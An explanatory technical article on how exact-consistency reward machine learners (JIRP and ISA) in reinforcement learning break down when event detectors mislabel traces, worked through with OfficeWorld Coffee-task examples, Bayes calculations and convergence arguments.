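# How reward machine learners that must fit every trace fail when event detectors make errors

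## Reward machines, event detectors and how detector error is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many episodes, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect as much reward as it can.

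Most standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the latest transition (the agent's previous state, its action and the state that followed). Many ordinary tasks break this assumption because the reward also depends on what the agent did earlier. A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, restores the assumption. It is a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment, changes state as events occur and outputs rewards on its own transitions. Its current state acts as the agent's memory of its progress through the task.

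Engineers can write a reward machine by hand, or a learner can infer one from the agent's recorded episodes. Either way, the machine receives information about the environment only as yes-or-no events, which must be detected by something like a sensor or an image classifier. In 2024, Parać, Nodari and colleagues pointed out in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* that methods for learning reward machines assumed perfect detection, though robot sensors are seldom perfect.

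### The Coffee task

The usual small example is OfficeWorld, a grid 12 cells wide and 9 high. The agent sees its own position and moves up, down, left or right; a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The layout that Parać and colleagues print has special cells for two coffee machines, one office, a mail room, four locations called A to D, and six decorations.

In the Coffee task, the agent must go to a coffee machine and then to the office without stepping on a decoration. The reward is 1 for finishing and 0 for everything else. An agent that steps into the office therefore gets 1 if it visited a coffee machine on the way, but 0 if it came straight from its starting cell. Its position is the same in both cases, so no function of position alone can give the right reward.

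The agent could condition its behaviour on its whole history instead, but histories grow without limit, and only a handful of events in them matter. A proposition is a yes-or-no event such as "the agent is at a coffee machine". A step's label is the set of propositions that hold at that step. Most labels in OfficeWorld are empty because most cells hold nothing. A trace is the sequence of labels over an episode. The labelling function produces the label for each transition, and in practice it consists of one detector per proposition.

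### The reward machine, formally

A reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, P, δᵘ, δʳ, u₀, u_A, u_R⟩, where

- U is a finite set of machine states and P is the set of propositions;
- δᵘ takes a machine state and a label and returns the next machine state;
- δʳ takes a pair of machine states and returns the reward for moving from the first to the second;
- u₀ is the initial state, u_A the accepting state (task done) and u_R the rejecting state (task failed beyond recovery).

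The correct machine for the Coffee task has four states: the three special ones and u₁, which means the agent has coffee but still needs to reach the office. From u₀, a label with coffee and neither office nor decoration leads to u₁. From u₁, a label with the office and no decoration leads to u_A and gives a reward of 1. A label that contains coffee and office together leads directly from u₀ to u_A, also with a reward of 1. From either u₀ or u₁, a label with a decoration leads to u_R and gives a reward of 0. On any other label, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0.

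Parać and colleagues trace one short episode through it. The agent starts at column 4, row 6, moves left onto a coffee machine, moves right again, and then goes down twice, into the office. The trace has five labels, one for the starting cell and one for each move:

⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩

The machine starts in u₀ and stays there after the first label, which is empty. The second label moves it to u₁, where it stays through two more empty labels, and the last label moves it to u_A. The traversal is u₀, u₀, u₁, u₁, u₁, u_A. If the agent had gone to the office first, the machine would have stayed in u₀, because the office label alone triggers no edge there, and the agent would still have had to complete the whole task.

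Because the machine state carries this memory, the reward once again depends only on the present, provided that "the present" means the pair of environment state and machine state. Ordinary algorithms then apply. In Q-learning, for example, the agent keeps a value q(s, u, a) for each environment state s, machine state u and action a, and after each step nudges it towards

δʳ(u, u′) + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, u′, a′), with u′ = δᵘ(u, L),

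where L is the label, s′ the new environment state and γ a discount on future reward. The label enters this update only through u′, but u′ fixes both the reward and the entry of the table that the agent consults next. A wrong label can therefore corrupt both.

Traces fall into three classes. A goal trace comes from an episode that terminated with the task achieved. A dead-end trace comes from an episode that terminated without success, as when the agent steps on a decoration. An incomplete trace comes from an episode that had not terminated, perhaps because the agent ran out of steps. A machine is valid for a trace if its traversal ends in u_A for a goal trace, u_R for a dead-end trace, or any other state for an incomplete trace.

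### Two kinds of detector error

A detector can report an event that did not occur (a false firing) or fail to report one that did (a missed event). Sensitivity is the probability that the detector fires when the event occurs, and specificity is the probability that it does not fire when the event does not occur. In their experiments, Parać and colleagues set sensitivity and specificity to the same value. One minus that value is then the per-step error rate, the probability that the detector is wrong at any single step, whether or not the event occurred.

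None of this yet answers the question that anyone relying on a label would ask: given that the coffee detector fired, how likely is it that the agent is at a coffee machine? Call this the posterior confidence. It depends on a third quantity, the prior, which is how often the event occurs at all. Bayes' rule combines them:

posterior = (sensitivity × prior) / (sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior))

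The numerator is the probability of a correct firing. The denominator is the probability of any firing, correct or false.

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the journal version of their 2024 work, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) work through an example in which two of the 108 cells hold coffee machines, so they take the prior to be 2/108. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.99, the posterior confidence after the detector fires is 0.6513.

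The figure is low for a detector that is right 99% of the time because the agent is rarely at a coffee machine. If 10,800 steps are spread evenly over the grid, the agent is at a coffee machine on 200 of them, and the detector fires on 198 and misses 2. On the other 10,600 steps, a 1% error rate produces 106 false firings. So 198 of 304 firings are correct, or about 65%. The office occupies only one cell in 108, so the figure for its detector is 48%, which means a firing is slightly more likely to be false than true. The coffee detector is far more reliable when it does not fire, since the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine is then about 0.0002.

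The prior in this calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to be in any cell. A trained agent heading for the coffee machine spends a larger share of its steps there, so a detector firing along its path is more than 65% likely to be correct. Posterior confidence therefore depends on where the agent goes as well as on the per-step error rate, which is a property of the detector alone.

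A second problem, which Parac and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their own method, is that their agent treats each step's posterior as new evidence when it updates its belief about the reward machine's state. Suppose the agent bumps against a wall and stays in one cell while the coffee detector keeps firing. Its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 after the first firing to 0.88 after the second and 0.96 after the third, even though in their example the later readings add no information about whether the cell holds a coffee machine.

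### From posterior confidence back to error rates

Papers in this area tend to state their noise levels as posterior confidence. To learn how often the detector errs, one has to run Bayes' rule backwards. Write c for the posterior confidence, p for the prior and e for the per-step error rate, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to 1 − e. In terms of odds the rule reads

c / (1 − c) = [(1 − e) / e] × [p / (1 − p)]

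and solving for e gives

e = 1 / (1 + [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]).

For coffee, (1 − p)/p is 106/2, or 53. A posterior confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so e = 1/(1 + 9 × 53) = 1/478, about 0.21%. The table gives e for the three noise levels that Parać and colleagues used in 2024, and for the two other propositions in the Coffee machine. These rates were calculated from the printed grid and appear in neither paper. The published runs used randomly generated maps and priors estimated from how often each event occurs, so the true rates will differ somewhat.

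| Proposition | Cells out of 108 | Error rate at posterior 0.9 | at 0.8 | at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 | 0.21% | 0.47% | 1.85% |
| Office | 1 | 0.10% | 0.23% | 0.93% |
| Decoration | 6 | 0.65% | 1.45% | 5.56% |

So even in the harshest setting, where half of the coffee detector's firings are false, the detector is right more than 98% of the time.

In the journal paper, Parac and colleagues explain that they chose the detector's sensitivity and specificity so that their noise levels are posterior probabilities. At the 0.8 setting, 20% of the detector's firings are therefore false. Under the coffee prior, the detector errs on roughly one step in 213, which gives two or three wrong coffee reports in a Coffee episode of 500 steps, the longest they allow. They also call the noise level "sensor accuracy", the probability of correct detection, and describe the 0.8 setting as a "20%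 error rate". Read literally, that would mean an error on every fifth step, or a hundred wrong reports in the same episode.

One of their side experiments supports the lower figure. At the 80% setting, they used a cut-off to convert posteriors into yes-or-no labels. With a cut-off of 0.7, the agents identified events correctly and did well, while a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every event. This is the expected result if the posterior is 0.8 when a detector fires. If sensitivity and specificity had been 0.8 instead, the posterior when the coffee detector fired would have been about 0.07, and the 0.7 cut-off would also have rejected the event.

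Parać and colleagues explain this more clearly in their 2024 conference paper. They say the raw detector setting is not very informative to a human reader because its effect depends so much on the priors, so they choose it to produce posteriors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The 2024 paper uses "sensor confidence" for the common value of sensitivity and specificity, while the 2026 paper uses it for the posterior.

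Real classifiers are less uniform than any of these settings. In one test, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated detectors with linear classifiers trained on data from 1,000 random episodes. They scored each classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of firings that are correct, which is posterior confidence measured on data) and recall (another name for sensitivity). Over ten runs, the coffee classifier averaged 0.94, the office classifier 0.72 and the decoration classifier 0.59, with one decoration classifier as low as 0.40, so a single noise level would describe these detectors badly.

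### The outcome of the episode

This line of work assumes that the learner knows for certain how each episode ended, even when the event labels are wrong. The assumption goes back to the noise-free setting. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) give the agent an observation at every step, along with two flags that indicate whether the current state is terminal and whether it is a goal. Both flags come directly from the environment, not from the event detectors. The later work on noisy labels adds errors to the labels but not to the flags.

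Parac and colleagues defend this by assuming a supervisor, perhaps a human, who can accurately judge whether the task is complete. That is plausible for coffee delivery, where the person at the desk knows whether they got a cup. It is less plausible for a robot that has to judge its own success with the same camera that feeds its detectors, and the setting does not cover that case.

Under this assumption, a detector error can change what a trace contains but not its class. If the coffee detector misses its one event in the earlier five-step episode, the trace becomes ⟨{}, {}, {}, {}, {office}⟩. It still counts as a goal trace because the agent fetched and delivered the coffee, but on this trace the correct Coffee machine never leaves u₀.

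## How learners that must fit every trace find a machine

When the coffee detector misses its one event, the correct Coffee machine disagrees with a trace that the agent produced. How much harm this does depends on how the learner handles the disagreement. JIRP and ISA are exact-consistency learners, which means they accept only a machine that agrees with every trace they have stored. Their designers assumed that detectors never err.

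### The counterexample loop

Both learners work inside the agent's training, in a loop:

1. The agent acts, using the current machine to track its progress and the current policy to pick actions.
2. The learner compares the machine's prediction with what the environment returned. If the two agree, training continues.
3. If they disagree, the trace is a counterexample, and the learner stores it for good.
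4. The learner searches for a machine with as few states as possible that agrees with all stored traces.
5. The agent switches to the new machine and resets or adapts its policy, because its old q-values refer to the states of the old machine.

These learners search for a small machine because a large one could fit every stored trace by giving each its own branch, and it would then predict nothing about the next trace. A machine with few states has to reuse them across traces, which lets it generalise.

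### JIRP: fitting a machine with a SAT solver

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) introduced JIRP. A trace in JIRP is a pair (λ, ρ), where λ is the sequence of labels and ρ is the sequence of rewards from the environment, with one label and one reward per move. In JIRP, the four moves of the short Coffee episode give the labels ⟨{coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩ and the rewards ⟨0, 0, 0, 1⟩. The current machine H reads λ and outputs a sequence of rewards, H(λ). If H(λ) differs from ρ at any step, the trace is a counterexample, and JIRP adds it to the stored sample X.

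The learner must then solve what Xu and colleagues call the passive learning of reward machines. Given a finite sample X, it must construct a machine H with the fewest states such that H(λ) = ρ for every (λ, ρ) in X. "Passive" means that the learner cannot request more traces. Deciding whether a consistent machine with at most k states exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every sample.

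Xu and colleagues therefore propose a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula over true-or-false variables and looks for an assignment that makes it true. For each number of states k, the learner builds a formula φₖ with two properties:

- φₖ is satisfiable if and only if some machine with k states agrees with all of X;
- any satisfying assignment contains enough information to read off such a machine.

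The learner starts with φ₁ and adds a state each time the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable. The first satisfiable formula in this iterative deepening search gives a smallest consistent machine. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) uses the same search and adds that the search requires a known upper bound on the number of states. Without one, the learner has no rule for stopping if the formulas keep turning out unsatisfiable.

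The 2019 version of the JIRP paper gives the two properties but does not print the formula. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, define variables for transitions and outputs in a later learner that shares three authors with JIRP. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) has a similar encoding, with variables for the state that the machine has reached at each step of a trace. For an ordinary reward machine, the three kinds of variable are:

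- d(p, ℓ, q), true if the machine moves from state p to state q on label ℓ;
- o(p, ℓ, r), true if the machine outputs reward r on reading ℓ in state p;
- x(λ, p), true if the machine is in state p after reading λ, where λ is now a prefix of a stored trace (its first few labels).

Four groups of constraints connect them:

- **Determinism.** For each p and ℓ, exactly one d(p, ℓ, q) and exactly one o(p, ℓ, r) is true.
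- **Start.** x(ε, u₀) is true, where ε is the empty prefix and u₀ the initial state.
- **Movement.** If x(λ, p) and d(p, ℓ, q) are true, so is x(λℓ, q), for every prefix λℓ of a stored trace.
- **Consistency.** If x(λ, p) is true, so is o(p, ℓ, r), where r is the reward that the environment gave when ℓ followed λ.

The determinism constraint is common in this field. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) also imposes it, though its learner works from an agent's behaviour without access to rewards.

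The consistency group contains a constraint for every step of every stored trace. The solver must satisfy all of these hard constraints, so a single step can make φₖ unsatisfiable.

In the Coffee task, suppose that X holds only the trace above. Then φ₁ is satisfiable, because a one-state machine that outputs a reward of 1 on {office} and 0 on everything else fits that trace. Next, the agent walks straight to the office. Its labels are ⟨{}, {office}⟩ and its rewards are ⟨0, 0⟩, but the machine outputs ⟨0, 1⟩, so the learner adds this trace to X. Now φ₁ requires the single state to output both 1 and 0 on {office}. A deterministic machine cannot do this, so the learner moves on to φ₂.

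Two different machines satisfy φ₂. The correct one moves to its second state on {coffee} and gives a reward at the office only in that state. The other ignores coffee, switches state on every empty label, and gives a reward at the office only in its first state. It works because the rewarded trace has two empty labels before the office and the unrewarded trace has one. Both machines fit the traces in X, so the solver may return either. If it returns the wrong one, the agent can reveal the error by bumping into a wall once on its way to the office without coffee. This produces the labels ⟨{}, {}, {office}⟩ and no reward, but the machine predicts a reward of 1. With this third trace in X, φ₂ is still satisfiable, but only by machines that track coffee.

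For the first two traces and k = 2, the formula has 38 variables, counting only the labels that occur. Each further step with a new prefix adds k more, and each added state enlarges all three groups. Xu and colleagues concede that SAT solving does not scale to large problems.

For their own experiments, they used RPNI-RM, a faster heuristic adapted from a standard algorithm for inferring automata. It first builds a tree with a branch for every distinct stored prefix, which fits all the stored traces. It then merges pairs of states, undoing any merge that makes the machine disagree with a trace. It runs in time polynomial in the total number of symbols in the traces. The resulting machine fits every stored trace but may have more states than necessary.

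In the basic algorithm, each counterexample triggers a new search and resets all q-values. In the experiments, the learner instead collected counterexamples over a batch of 30 or 100 episodes before searching again. The agent then copied q-values from an old machine state to a new one if both states produced the same rewards on every possible sequence of labels.

### JIRP's guarantee and its use of correct labels

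Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes goes to infinity. The proof requires the learner to return a smallest consistent machine every time. It also requires episodes of at least

2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true machine, the one that generates the rewards.

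Most of the proof is an argument that the learner can revise its machine only finitely often:

- The true machine agrees with every stored trace.
- The learner always returns a smallest consistent machine, so it never returns one with more states than the true machine.
- Each new machine agrees with all the counterexamples that defeated earlier machines, so no defeated machine comes back.
- Only finitely many machines exist up to a given size, so the revisions stop.

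The last machine agrees with the true machine on every sequence of labels that the environment can produce. If the two disagreed on any such sequence, they would also disagree on one short enough to fit into one episode. The agent sometimes acts at random, so it would eventually produce this short sequence, and the learner would have to revise again, which contradicts the assumption that it had stopped.

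The first bullet depends on correct labels. Xu and colleagues say it holds by definition, which is true in their model because the labelling function is a fixed function of each transition and the rewards are exactly what the true machine outputs on those labels. Once a detector errs, the stored labels are no longer the ones that determined the rewards. The true machine can then disagree with a stored trace, and the limit on the number of states no longer follows. The last step of the proof also needs correct labels, because the rewards in the new trace must be the ones the true machine assigns to that trace's labels. In their motivating example of a car that must obey right-of-way rules, Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that the car correctly senses whether it is on a priority road.

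Even with perfect detectors, the theorem does not cover their experiments. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails for RPNI-RM, though they report that policies usually still converged to optimal ones. The theorem also requires far longer episodes than they used. In a grid of 108 cells, the factor 2^(|M|+1) in the required length is alone about 6.5 × 10³², while their OfficeWorld episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The bound is only a sufficient condition, and Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues later proved a similar theorem in which the required length grows polynomially with the sizes of the environment and the machines. For a four-state machine on the same grid, this comes to a few thousand steps.

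### ISA: fitting a machine with a logic program

Induction of Subgoal Automata (ISA), by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, learns the kind of machine drawn earlier for the Coffee task, with an accepting state, a rejecting state, and a reward of 1 for entering the accepting state. Each trace it learns from contains labels and an outcome class but no rewards.

The learner checks for counterexamples at every step. It finds one if the environment reports a goal when the machine is not in u_A, if the environment reports a dead end when the machine is not in u_R, or if the episode is still running when the machine has already entered u_A or u_R. The learner then stores the trace up to that step and immediately searches for a new machine, except at the start of training, when it waits for the first goal trace. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that without this wait, the learner kept refining the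 routes to the rejecting state in tasks with many dead ends.

They write both traces and machines in answer set programming, a logic language in which a program consists of facts and rules, and its solutions are sets of facts that satisfy the rules. The five-label Coffee trace ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩ becomes

obs(coffee, 1). obs(office, 4). step(0). step(1). step(2). step(3). step(4). last(4).

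A machine is a list of edges plus rules for when each edge is closed. For example, the edge from u₀ to u₁ requires coffee without the office, which takes one fact and two rules (with "closed" in place of the paper's symbol):

ed(u₀, u₁, 1).
closed(u₀, u₁, 1, T) :- not obs(coffee, T), step(T).
closed(u₀, u₁, 1, T) :- obs(office, T), step(T).

The first rule closes the edge at any step T without coffee, and the second closes it at any step with the office. Learning when an edge is closed keeps each rule to one condition, so nobody has to guess how many conditions an edge will need.

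A further set of fixed rules runs the machine. The machine starts in u₀, follows an edge if that edge exists and is not closed, and otherwise stays in its current state. The program derives the fact "accept" if the machine is in u_A after the last step, and "reject" if it is in u_R.

ILASP, a system that learns answer set programs from examples, then looks for the edges. Each stored trace becomes one example with a required result:

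- a goal trace must give "accept" and not "reject";
- a dead-end trace must give "reject" and not "accept";
- an incomplete trace must give neither.

ILASP returns a smallest set of edges and rules that produces the required result on every example. Extra constraints keep the machine deterministic by ensuring that if two edges lead from one state to different states, one edge requires a proposition that the other forbids.

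An ISA edge carries a logical formula that can match many labels, which helps it generalise. A JIRP edge applies to one exact label, as Furelos-Blanco and colleagues confirmed with the JIRP authors. OfficeWorld has eight propositions and so 256 possible labels. ISA's edge for "coffee and not office" covers both {coffee} and {coffee, mail}, while JIRP has to learn a separate edge for each.

### Iterative deepening and symmetry breaking in ISA

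ILASP requires the machine's states as input, so ISA also uses iterative deepening. It begins with u₀, u_A and u_R and adds one ordinary state each time ILASP finds no solution. It never removes a state, since adding traces cannot make a smaller machine fit. The final machine has the fewest states possible under a preset limit on the number of edges from one state to another. This limit was one in the main experiments.

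Each added state makes the search much larger. ILASP chooses from a pool of possible facts and rules, and every subset of the pool is a candidate machine. In OfficeWorld, with one edge allowed between each ordered pair of states, the pool has 102 facts and rules for a four-state machine, 204 for five states and 340 for six. These counts follow from the published definition of the pool, before any restrictions.

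Many of these candidates are the same machine with its states numbered differently. The ordinary states can be numbered in any order, so a machine with three of them appears in 3! = 6 versions, and one with six appears in 720. To avoid searching through the copies, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues require the states to be numbered in the order in which a breadth-first search from u₀ would reach them, with ties settled by a fixed ordering of the edge formulas. They prove that every machine has exactly one such numbering, so the constraint removes duplicates without removing any machine.

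### What trace compression removes

Until an agent first reaches the goal, it acts more or less at random, and its traces can be long and full of irrelevant events. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues therefore compress traces before passing them to ILASP. They compare their compression to that of another learner, which merges consecutive equal labels into one. That learner shortens ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩ to ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {office}⟩, which still has an empty label between coffee and office.

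They say only that the two schemes are similar, so the comparison alone does not show whether ISA also drops the empty labels that remain.

Removing repeats is harmless only if a repeated label never changes the machine's state. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* calls machines that meet this condition non-stuttering, meaning that a label that leads into a state never also leads out of it. The Coffee machine is non-stuttering because a second coffee label leaves it in u₁. A machine for a task such as "stay at the coffee machine for three steps" is not, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that ISA can learn to count consecutive events only from uncompressed traces.

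### ISA's guarantee

The convergence theorem for ISA says that if the target machine lies in the finite set of machines that ILASP can express, the learner revises only finitely often before it reaches the target or an equivalent machine. Each revision is triggered by a trace that the current machine does not fit. The learner stores that trace, and every later machine has to fit it, so a rejected machine cannot come back. Since the set is finite, the revisions must end.

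This argument works whether the labels are right or wrong, as long as all the machines come from one finite set. Correct labels guarantee this because the target machine fits every correctly labelled trace, so iterative deepening never has to go beyond the target's number of states. If the target doesn't fit a stored trace, the learner may have to add states, and each new state enlarges the set. When they define their tasks, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the history of labels is enough to determine whether an episode has ended and whether the agent reached the goal.

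"Equivalent" here means equivalent on the traces that the agent can produce. In one of their example grids, the agent cannot reach the office without crossing a coffee machine. The smallest consistent machine for that grid gives reward for reaching the office without requiring coffee, and no episode there can contradict it. They avoid this problem by training on 50 randomly generated grids at once, so that some have a route to the office without coffee.

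The theorem does not cover the policy. Q-learning over pairs of environment state and machine state converges to an optimal policy once the machine stops changing, but each revision of the machine resets all q-values. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also tried a hierarchical agent that learns a separate policy for satisfying each edge formula. This agent can keep those policies when the machine changes, though its overall policy may be suboptimal. In one run of the Coffee task, the hierarchical agent recovered quickly after the machine changed at around episode 300, while the Q-learning agent needed more episodes.

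### Performance without noise

For JIRP, Xu and colleagues report training steps but no running times for the learner. They averaged ten runs in each of three domains. JIRP converged within 100,000 steps on the driving task, 150,000 steps across four OfficeWorld tasks and 400,000 steps across four tasks in a Minecraft-like grid. The two comparison methods, Q-learning with a memory of which events had occurred and a hierarchical agent, stayed near zero reward on the driving task for up to two million steps. They reached 60% of the optimal reward in OfficeWorld within 200,000 steps and 50% in the Minecraft-like grid within 600,000. These runs used RPNI-RM, so they don't measure how well the SAT search performs.

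Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give much more detailed figures for ISA. They ran each setting 20 times, using ILASP2 on 3.4 GHz desktop processors with a limit of two hours per search. The times below are totals over all the searches in a run, for the hierarchical agent with extra reward signals to guide it. Besides OfficeWorld, the figures cover CraftWorld, where the agent collects materials and uses tools in order, and WaterWorld, where it touches moving coloured balls in order.

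| Task | States in smallest machine | Learner time (s) | Stored traces | Mean trace length | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee (OfficeWorld) | 4 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 2.8 | – |
| CoffeeMail (OfficeWorld) | 6 | 18.9 | 29.0 | 4.0 | – |
| VisitABCD (OfficeWorld) | 6 | 163.2 | 54.9 | 5.5 | – |
| MakeShears (CraftWorld) | 5 | 2.0 | 16.2 | 3.4 | – |
| GetGold (CraftWorld) | 6 | 60.7 | 30.6 | 4.0 | – |
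| MakeBed (CraftWorld) | 7 | 2,140 | 37.1 | 4.0 | 5 |
| MakeAxe (CraftWorld) | 7 | 2,990 | 46.6 | 4.3 | 4 |
| GetGem (CraftWorld) | 8 | 6,179 | 116.8 | 5.2 | 9 |
| Red, green, blue, cyan (WaterWorld) | 5 | 111.8 | 61.4 | 5.5 | – |

The averages leave out the runs that timed out, so they are too low for the three hardest tasks. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also made learning easier by compressing the traces, ruling out machines with cycles and allowing only one edge between each ordered pair of states. The figures date from around 2020, so the table is more useful for comparing tasks than for estimating current speeds.

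With perfect labels, the Coffee task is easy. The learner needs fewer than nine short traces and less than half a second in total. On average, 2.4 of the stored traces are goal traces, 3.0 are dead ends and 3.2 are incomplete.

The time needed to find a machine rises steeply with the number of states. MakeBed needs one more state than GetGold and a similar number of traces, but takes about 35 times as long. More traces also seem to increase the time. MakeShears and the four-colour WaterWorld task both need five states, but WaterWorld needs nearly four times as many traces and takes 56 times as long. The domains differ in other ways, so the extra traces may not explain the whole difference.

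Where the learner finished in time, agents with learned machines did about as well as agents that had a handwritten machine from the start.

### A learner that optimises a score

A reward machine learner does not have to fit every trace perfectly. In 2019, Toro Icarte and colleagues published LRM, which treats the search for a machine as an optimisation problem. As Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe it, the agent first collects traces by acting at random for a fixed number of steps. A local search then looks for a machine, with no more than a preset number of states, that is good at predicting the next label that differs from the current one. LRM's traces never contain the same label twice in a row.

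LRM still relearns when it meets counterexamples, but it compares machines by how well they predict across all the traces instead of looking for the smallest one that reproduces every outcome. A badly fitting trace worsens a machine's score, whereas in JIRP or ISA it would rule the machine out.

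## What one wrong label does to the learning problem

Once an exact-consistency learner has stored a corrupted trace, every machine it returns must reproduce that trace's outcome. If another stored trace has the same labels but a different outcome, no machine fits both. Otherwise a larger machine will usually fit, though some of its states may match no stage of the real task. Both cases arise in the Coffee task. Unless stated otherwise, the traces below are in compressed form, and the learner receives the correct outcome of each episode.

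### The same labels with different outcomes

Suppose the agent fetches coffee and takes it to the office. This produces the goal trace ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩. In another episode, the agent walks to the office without coffee, but the coffee detector fires falsely on the way. The task isn't done, so the episode doesn't end when the agent reaches the office. The trace is again ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩, but this time it is incomplete.

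A reward machine is deterministic, so the same labels always take it to the same state. That state must be u_A to fit the goal trace but neither u_A nor u_R to fit the incomplete trace, so no machine can fit both, however many states it has.

Iterative deepening therefore stops only at a time limit or a maximum number of states. ISA keeps adding states, and by ten states its pool for OfficeWorld has grown to 1,224 facts and rules. JIRP has the same problem if two of its traces have identical labels but different rewards, because φₖ is then unsatisfiable for every k.

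A missed event has the same effect. If the agent delivers coffee but the detector misses the visit to the coffee machine, it records the goal trace ⟨{office}⟩. An agent that walks straight to the office without coffee produces the same trace, labelled incomplete. The order of the two traces doesn't matter. If the corrupted trace comes first, the learner returns a machine that accepts as soon as the agent reaches the office, and the next straight walk is a counterexample.

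The other detectors can cause contradictions too. If the office detector fires falsely after the agent has collected coffee, the learner stores ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ as an incomplete trace. A false decoration detection is worse because it can cause a contradiction wherever the agent goes next. The correct machine moves to u_R at once while the episode continues, so the learner stores ⟨{decoration}⟩ as an incomplete trace. An agent that really steps on a decoration produces a dead-end trace with the same labels.

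According to Parac and colleagues, labels must preserve enough of the history to determine both the reward and whether the episode has ended. One wrong label can break this condition by removing the only difference between two histories that the task treats differently.

A learner could detect a contradiction without any search. Leaving aside ISA's limit on edges, some machine fits the stored traces unless

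- two traces with the same labels belong to different classes, or
- a goal or dead-end trace forms the opening of a longer trace from another class, since a machine cannot leave u_A or u_R.

Unless two traces have the same labels up to some step but different rewards at that step, a tree-shaped reward machine with a branch for each distinct sequence of opening labels fits every trace. The search therefore never needs to try machines with more states than that tree. Xu and colleagues assumed correct labels and did not include a check for conflicting traces in JIRP.

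### How a spurious state arises

Now suppose the learner has stored four correctly labelled traces:

- ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩, goal
- ⟨{office}⟩, incomplete
- ⟨{B}, {office}⟩, incomplete
- ⟨{coffee}, {A}, {B}, {office}⟩, goal

The correct Coffee machine fits all four. It has two non-terminal states (states other than u_A and u_R), namely u₀ and u₁.

The agent then walks to the office through location A, without coffee, and the coffee detector fires falsely before A. This gives the incomplete trace ⟨{coffee}, {A}, {office}⟩. The correct machine moves to u₁ on the false coffee label and to u_A at the office, although the episode is still running, so the learner stores the trace. No other stored trace has the same labels, so there is no contradiction, but the learner now needs more than two non-terminal states to fit every stored trace.

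To prove this, take any machine that fits all five traces. Let s be its state after {coffee}, and t its state after {coffee} and then {A}.

- **s and t are non-terminal.** The corrupted trace passes through both and ends in neither u_A nor u_R, which a machine cannot leave once it has entered them.
- **s is not u₀.** The office label leads from s to u_A, because ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ is a goal trace. It does not lead from u₀ to u_A, because ⟨{office}⟩ is incomplete.
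- **t is not s.** The office label does not lead from t to u_A, because the corrupted trace is incomplete.
- **t is not u₀.** From t, the labels {B} and {office} lead to u_A, because ⟨{coffee}, {A}, {B}, {office}⟩ is a goal trace. From u₀ they do not, because ⟨{B}, {office}⟩ is incomplete.

So u₀, s and t are three different non-terminal states. Three are also enough, because we can add a state u₂ to the correct machine, with an edge from u₁ to u₂ on A and an edge back on B, and let the office label have no effect in u₂.

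The state u₂ is spurious. Under this machine, an agent that passes A while carrying coffee must visit B before it gets credit for reaching the office. The Coffee task has no such rule, but a policy trained on the machine would have to account for it. The machine still fits every stored trace, so those traces contain no evidence of a mistake.

Because u₁ and u₂ form a cycle, the learner needs more states if it rules out machines with cycles, as Furelos-Blanco and colleagues did in their main experiments. Three non-terminal states can still fit the five traces without a cycle if B leads from u₂ straight to u_A. That machine fails when the agent carries coffee past A to B and the episode doesn't end. The learner then stores ⟨{coffee}, {A}, {B}⟩ as an incomplete trace and needs a fourth non-terminal state, when two would have been enough without the false firing.

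The spurious state lasts until the agent actually carries coffee past A to the office. This produces the goal trace ⟨{coffee}, {A}, {office}⟩, but the reward machine ends in u₂, so the learner stores the trace as a counterexample. The store now contains the same labels with two different outcomes, so no reward machine can fit both. How soon this happens depends on how often the agent passes A between the coffee machine and the office.

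### Compression and contradictions

Parac and colleagues' compression rule removes all empty labels, then merges consecutive identical labels. They say it follows earlier work, including ISA, which suggests that ISA also drops empty labels.

Compression makes contradictions more likely because it discards the timing of events. For example, 190 different traces of up to 20 moves contain one coffee label, end with the office label and are otherwise empty. They all compress to ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩, so a false coffee detection at any point on the way to the office contradicts a genuine delivery of any length.

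JIRP keeps one label per move, so the same error often leads to a spurious state instead. In the OfficeWorld grid, the genuine delivery gives the labels ⟨{coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩ and a reward of 1 at the end. The direct two-move walk from the starting cell to the office gives ⟨{}, {office}⟩ and no reward when labelled correctly. If the coffee detector fires falsely on the first move, the labels become ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩, also with no reward.

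A machine can fit all three traces with three states instead of the usual two. It moves to its second state on coffee and to its third on the next empty label, and it gives a reward at the office only in the third, so it requires at least one empty step between coffee and office. This requirement is harmless in this grid, where the office is several moves from the coffee machine the agent used. But if the false firing came two or three moves before the office, the machine would need more states to count more steps.

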